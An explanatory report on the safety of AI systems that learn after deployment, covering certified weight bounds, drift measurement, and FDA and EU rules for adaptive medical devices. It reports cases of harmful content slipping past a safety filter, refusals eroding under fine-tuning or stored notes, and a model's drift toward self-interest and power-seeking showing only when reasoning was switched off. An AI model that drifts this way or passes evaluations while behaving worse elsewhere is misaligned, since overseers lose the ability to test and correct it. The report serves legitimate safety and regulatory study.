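Some object that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments on existing systems can settle the question. This is reasonable, though it leaves open whether the approach is practical. Others would rely on the methods of traditional online learning, where engineers test after every step. Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that this works for a narrow system with a defined task but not for one that does thousands of things for each user. They also doubt that output filters are enough, because a system could develop new abilities that its filters miss or catch too late. The Llama-Guard-3 experiments add to this doubt, because new kinds of harmful material got past a frozen filter even though the system it guarded wasn't learning.

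### Certifying a region of weights

Another approach is to prove a limit on D. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region of weights in which every network keeps a chosen property, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Any training method can then propose an update. If the new weights fall outside the region, the software moves them to the nearest point inside, much as a flight controller can keep its gain within a fixed limit.

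The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Suppose a classifier flags a message when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The current weights are (2, −1), and a hateful message with features (1, 0.5) scores 1.5. If each weight can move by at most 0.9, the lowest possible score is 1.5 − 0.9 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15, so every classifier in the box still flags this message. If training on new data would change the weights to (0.4, −0.5), the software raises the first weight to 1.1, the edge of the box, and the message then scores 0.85.

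For a network with several layers, the software passes the lower and upper limits through each layer in turn, which takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally. It does this for every example in a test set and counts those the network is guaranteed to get right even in the worst case. An optimiser then enlarges the box as long as this worst-case accuracy stays above the required level.

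The box doesn't depend on the new data or the learning rule, so even an attacker who controlled all the new data couldn't push the network out of it. The Lyapunov proof for flight controllers, by contrast, covers only one learning rule.

To allow for the limited size of the test set, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) from the certified accuracy, where N is the number of test examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. For 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, this is 3.9 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 90% supports a guarantee of about 86%. The test examples must not have been used to choose the box. The formula also needs many more examples to give useful guarantees about rare harms. Guaranteeing a harmful rate below 2% after measuring a worst case of 1% would take about 15,000 examples, though a formula designed for rare events would need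 fewer.

The tests covered small image networks and classifiers for hate speech and for the sentiment of reviews in several languages. In one test, a small network learned handwritten digits in five successive pairs. When the network was given the pair each image came from, all the continual learning methods stayed accurate on earlier pairs. When it had to choose among all the digits learned so far, every method's accuracy fell as more pairs were added. The certified network remained competitive and had a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Learning two tasks with the certified method took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

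The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful, because the optimiser can enlarge it by giving room to weights that hardly matter and none to those the next task needs to change. In one test with digits, accuracy on the second task was only 20%. It averaged 73% when the researchers used a few examples of that task to choose which weights had room to change. This method works only if the developer has some idea of what the network will learn next.

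In the hate-speech tests, five language models from different companies turned each message into a list of numbers. Their weights stayed fixed, and only a single layer on top learned. The researchers certified that layer's accuracy on one collection of online comments and then trained it on five others. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the method can in principle handle arbitrarily large models, but these experiments don't test that because they never changed the language models' weights.

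The limits treat each unit separately, so they include combinations of values that can't occur. For example, if two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the calculation allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so in a deep network the limits may let the early layers change so little that they are effectively frozen.

Even a tight certificate would cover only the chosen property on data like the test set. For example, it could guarantee that a chatbot still refuses 95% of requests like those on a list, even as the chatbot becomes more willing to help with a kind of request not on the list. It also assumes that the listed requests stay typical of what people ask.

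### Measuring drift, and what a null result can hide

Even if nobody can prove a limit on drift, developers can measure it and state how much their test could have missed. Kaplan takes the idea from laboratories, where technicians compare a scale's readings with each other and with known weights. The test has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether a model declines access or resources it doesn't need. It also has 30 questions on accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, and 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies each reply as aligned or misaligned.

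Kaplan first compared two sets of replies from each of 40 model versions. The difference in self-interest was statistically significant for 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share of harmful ones from none to all. Kaplan compared each trained version with the one trained only on correct answers.

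The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned before answering and 6.5 to 8 when it didn't. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so this part of the test could not reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge would barely help, because most of the noise came from the models' own random variation.

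When Kaplan found no drift, the report of that result included a bound. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers stayed within 3 points of the model trained on correct ones. A developer might well have approved it. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower:

| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) | Internal "power-seeking" reading (% of full shift) |
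|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The bound held for the setting Kaplan tested but not for the other one. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A cap of 256 tokens of reasoning was enough to hide about four fifths of the drift in the 75% model. The model apparently wasn't concealing bad intentions, since its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers and a reader would have found little in it to object to.

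Kaplan's study covers two small models, and the experimenter chose the changes made to them. The comparison with a version trained only on correct advice is also hard to reproduce for a model that learns from its users, because nobody has a matching set of harmless conversations. A developer could still compare the current version with the approved one, which would show that the model had changed but not which conversations caused the change.

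### Which proposed safeguards have evidence behind them

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several safeguards for models that learn in use, but says none is fully developed. The evidence for them is uneven.

A drift bound would require a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from its tested state. Certified boxes show this can work for small networks and single layers. For a large language model, a developer could easily measure how far the weights have moved, but that distance predicts behaviour poorly. Because refusals can collapse abruptly, the limit would have to be below a threshold nobody knows in advance. A bound on measured behaviour makes more sense, provided it covers every setting in which people use the model.

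Update logs are the most practical suggestion. OpenAI's goblin investigation shows that records of data and rewards can help engineers trace a strange habit to its source, though only after they have noticed it. With a log and old checkpoints, they can also remove suspect data and retrain from an earlier version. But a log doesn't show in advance what an update will do, and a personal assistant's log would contain a lot of private conversation.

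Another suggestion is to keep the safety behaviour in a stable part, separate from the part that learns. Freezing the original weights isn't enough. Kaplan did this by training the models with LoRA, but their behaviour still shifted by up to 43 points because the added weights altered what the original ones produced. A separate frozen filter is a cleaner division, since the learning model can't change it, but it still needs maintenance when new harmful material arrives. Sandoval and Topcu could restore their filter's performance in 79 of 100 cases by updating only the small add-on networks. The other 21 would have required retraining the filter itself or more labelled examples than the budget allowed.

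The most ambitious idea is to monitor a model's internal structure. If researchers knew which 50 features produce refusals, they could check those after every update instead of asking the model thousands of questions. Kaplan's internal readings give this some support, because they rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data even while the model's answers looked normal. But training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, and it didn't make the model more self-interested. Readings from two training runs on the same data also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. Developers can therefore use internal readings to decide when to test more carefully, but not yet to tell whether a change is harmful.

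The initiative would also give regulators a continuous view of how a model behaves, but that view would depend on these same measurements and couldn't be more reliable than they are.

### Whether frozen models have the same problem

A frozen model's behavior can also change over time, because its answers depend on the conversation so far, its stored notes and the tools it can use. These changes can be large. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests when it had notes from its own successful work. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should start tracking changes over time in today's systems, without waiting for models that change their own weights.

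The objection is a good argument against relying on one test before release for any system with a memory, but frozen weights are still easier to test than changing ones. Notes affect a frozen model only while they are in its context, so a tester can add, edit or remove them and see how the model's behavior changes.

Context can also have a weaker effect than training on similar material. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question to the original Qwen model, with reasoning on. The model's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score with correct examples, while training on 6,000 harmful answers lowered it by 12 points. The amounts of material were very different, so this isn't a fair comparison of context and training. With the harmful examples, the model also ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 questions, compared with none when the examples were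 correct.

There are far too many possible notes and conversations to test them all, so D isn't really zero for a frozen model with a memory. But when a user reports a harmful answer, an investigator can load the same weights, notes and conversation and study the model that gave it. To do this for a model that learns in its weights, the investigator needs a copy of that user's weights from that day.

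## Rules for medical devices and other regulated systems that keep learning

Product safety law mostly assumes that a product stays the same after approval. A manufacturer describes a device, submits evidence about it and receives permission to sell it as described. If the device keeps learning, a hospital may end up using a version that no regulator has examined.

Traditionally, manufacturers have had to apply for approval again before each significant change. This is tolerable when a manufacturer improves a device every year or two, but a device that retrained itself every week could need 52 applications a year. American and European lawmakers have adopted similar alternatives that allow a range of changes to be approved in advance.

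Writers on the subject sometimes exaggerate how many devices keep learning in use. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the American rules, contrasts conventional software with AI models, which "evolve as they are exposed to new data". A frozen model doesn't change as it processes new patients' data. Its maker may still want to release better versions, which accounts for most of the demand for advance approval so far.

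### "Locked" and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the country. Its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications*, an April 2019 discussion paper about medical software that uses machine learning, distinguishes locked from adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA noted that the AI software it had authorised by then was typically locked.

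This definition of "locked" is hard to apply to any network with a state. A heart monitor with fixed weights may respond differently to the same heartbeat depending on the beats before it, so it counts as locked only if "input" means the whole recording since the last reset. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random does not count as locked, even if its weights are fixed.

The paper's other, more useful distinction divides adaptation into learning, in which the software works out how to change, and updating, in which the new version goes into use. A manufacturer can test the new version between the two stages. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves room for such a test, but a network that adjusts its weights after every input and uses the new weights immediately does not.

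In 2019, the FDA planned to review two documents, one specifying the intended changes to a device and the other the method for controlling them (Mulero, *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*, 2019). Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022. Under the agency's first final guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts of the 2024 version: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

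### What a change control plan contains

The FDA illustrated the 2024 version with six hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each intended change. The monitor will be retrained on more data to significantly reduce false alarms, without lowering its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, by more than a stated amount. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same ones.

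The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Engineers must keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass mark in advance. They compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that small losses in performance can't add up unnoticed. If a version fails for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

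In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others. For example, a retrained model and a newly supported sensor might each work well separately but badly together.

If the retrained monitor passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application, after updating the labelling and telling users. The FDA also describes a case in which the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one couldn't do, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer then has to submit a new application, because the plan didn't mention prediction or include a method for testing it.

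A manufacturer that doesn't follow its plan may be selling what American law calls an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

The law also limits how far devices can drift from one company's product to the next. A manufacturer can get many kinds of device cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

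### An update to a lung scan reader

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. The software, which the FDA authorised in 2024, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

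The company, IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears.) IMVARIA also had to show that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 191 of the 217 without it, compared with 188. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, so given these totals, version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the update did little or no harm, but weak evidence that it helped.

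The 10-point margin is rather generous. Version 1 found 41% of the patients with the disease, so a 10-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it had found. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1 points.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but those patients enrolled in registries and trials between 2005 and 2018. A new version could pass a test on their scans and still do badly on patients or scanners that have become common since. For this reason, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will add newer data or substitute it for the old.

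Fibresolve also didn't learn from its own use. IMVARIA trained the new network on the same group of patients as version 1, tested it, and treated it as a new release. Under the plan, IMVARIA didn't have to submit an application to the FDA for the change, but the device was a frozen model before and after it.

### Whether any approved device updates itself

Change control plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 went through the FDA's radiology panel.

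It's unclear whether any authorised device learns without a separate release step, because the count doesn't distinguish devices that update themselves from those whose engineers release new versions. In all six of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change before releasing it.

The FDA's 2024 guidance covers automatic updates, which it calls "continuous learning", and allows for devices that adapt continuously during use. The FDA suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for these updates and discuss them with the agency early.

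But a device that followed the rest of the guidance would still have something like a release step. Its software would have to collect suitable test data, keep it separate from the training data, test each new version and reject any that failed. This step could be automatic and take seconds if the device already had enough reliable test data.

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. If a test wrongly accepts an unsafe version 5% of the time, and the learning process produces 100 unsafe versions in a year, about five will pass. A manufacturer that wants daily updates therefore needs a stricter test than one that updates once a year, and a stricter test needs more patients.

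### What manufacturers and doctors think of the plans

The 2019 proposal drew over a hundred comments, many from manufacturers. According to JD Supra (2019), commenters mostly urged the FDA to clarify what it expected and to work with the groups already writing industry standards. The later guidance partly meets the first request by including worked examples and long lists of questions for applicants.

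According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, FDA digital health official Jessica Paulsen complained at a 2025 industry conference that companies kept proposing plans for changes that didn't need a new application anyway. She also asked for enough detail to give reviewers confidence in the changes. Manufacturers have a reason to keep plans broad, since a narrow plan covers fewer of the improvements they might later want to make.

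Surgeons have mostly worried about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, supports change control plans and warns that without good ones, useful improvements could be slow to reach patients. This argument is fair for planned improvements but weaker for unplanned ones, because a manufacturer that discovers an unexpected improvement still has to apply again.

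Doctors outside the company may also struggle to judge an update. Of the 168 public summaries for devices authorised in 2024, only 26 reported patients' race or ethnicity and 73 reported their sex. The FDA recommends that public documents describe the planned changes and the tests, but lets companies withhold trade secrets. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, for example, keep Fibresolve's full design and training procedure confidential.

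*From Bench to Bedside* makes a broader proposal, which is to govern health care AI through a "True Lifecycle Approach". The paper says this approach has some common ground with the FDA's own lifecycle approach but a different focus. A change control plan is narrow because it sets out the manufacturer's duties. A hospital could install a properly tested update and still use it on patients for whom it works badly.

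### What the EU AI Act says

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes "pre-determined by the provider" at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation "shall not constitute a substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". But a new intended purpose requires a new assessment, as does a change of software architecture that may affect compliance.

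Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

The FDA has several years of experience with advance approval. No company has had to rely on the EU's provisions for it yet, because the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the Act with the changes that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

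General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under separate rules that don't require approval before sale. Developers must document their models and keep that documentation current, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act, these duties continue when a company builds its own model into a system it sells.

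The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update doesn't create a new model with new duties. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. This threshold is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, because fine-tuning with far less computing power can weaken a model's refusals.

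### A threshold for each hospital

For high-risk systems and medical devices, both approaches let a system change within limits that the developer declares beforehand. The FDA asks for far more detail about those limits and how to test them. European aviation rules don't yet allow systems to learn in operation.

Suppose the intensive care monitor gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 1 and sounds the alarm above a threshold. Because patients differ between hospitals, the software adjusts the threshold at each hospital, but only between 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights stay fixed. Both the FDA's plans and the AI Act could allow this if the manufacturer described the range and the method of adjusting the threshold, and showed that both were safe.

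Raising the threshold never adds alarms, so for a given group of patients, sensitivity is lowest at 0.6 and false alarms are most frequent at 0.4. Testing these two settings therefore gives the worst result on each measure for the whole range.

This guarantee may not hold at a hospital with different patients, and a single hospital often has too few emergencies to check whether it does. If the monitor detects 36 of 40 emergencies, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

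The monitor could also create a feedback loop. Suppose it correctly warns of an emergency and the nurses treat the patient so quickly that nothing happens. If the software records this as a false alarm, it will raise the threshold, so good responses by the nurses will eventually cause it to miss more real emergencies. The limit of 0.6 keeps the threshold from rising past a setting the manufacturer has tested, even if nobody notices the mistake in the learning method. The developer should still fix the method, as Article 15 would require.

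### Abilities that nobody listed

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records, and the model updates its weights from doctors' corrections. After several months it has also become good at recommending drug doses. Nobody planned this, so it wasn't included in the application for regulatory approval.

On paper, both sets of rules cover this case. Dose recommendations would need a new application to the FDA, much like the monitor's ability to predict emergencies. In Europe, they would go beyond adapting how the model performs its existing function and would probably count as a new intended purpose.

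The manufacturer may not know that the model has crossed the boundary. In the FDA's example, engineers discovered the monitor's new ability during testing and wanted to advertise it. But the language model's manufacturer might not test for dose recommendations or plan to sell them, even as doctors begin to rely on them. Software can check whether a threshold is above 0.6, but it can't check a model for every ability it isn't supposed to have.

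A stricter boundary would limit what the system can do, whatever it has learned. For example, the manufacturer could block any output containing a dose that isn't already in the patient's record. This would stop the obvious recommendations, but the model could still influence treatment by leaving an existing dose out of a summary or describing it as unusually high.

The manufacturer could also commit to testing the model regularly for drift and to stopping its learning when a result falls outside an agreed range. These tests could enforce a declared limit on errors in summaries, but they would detect the new skill at recommending doses only if they included questions about doses.
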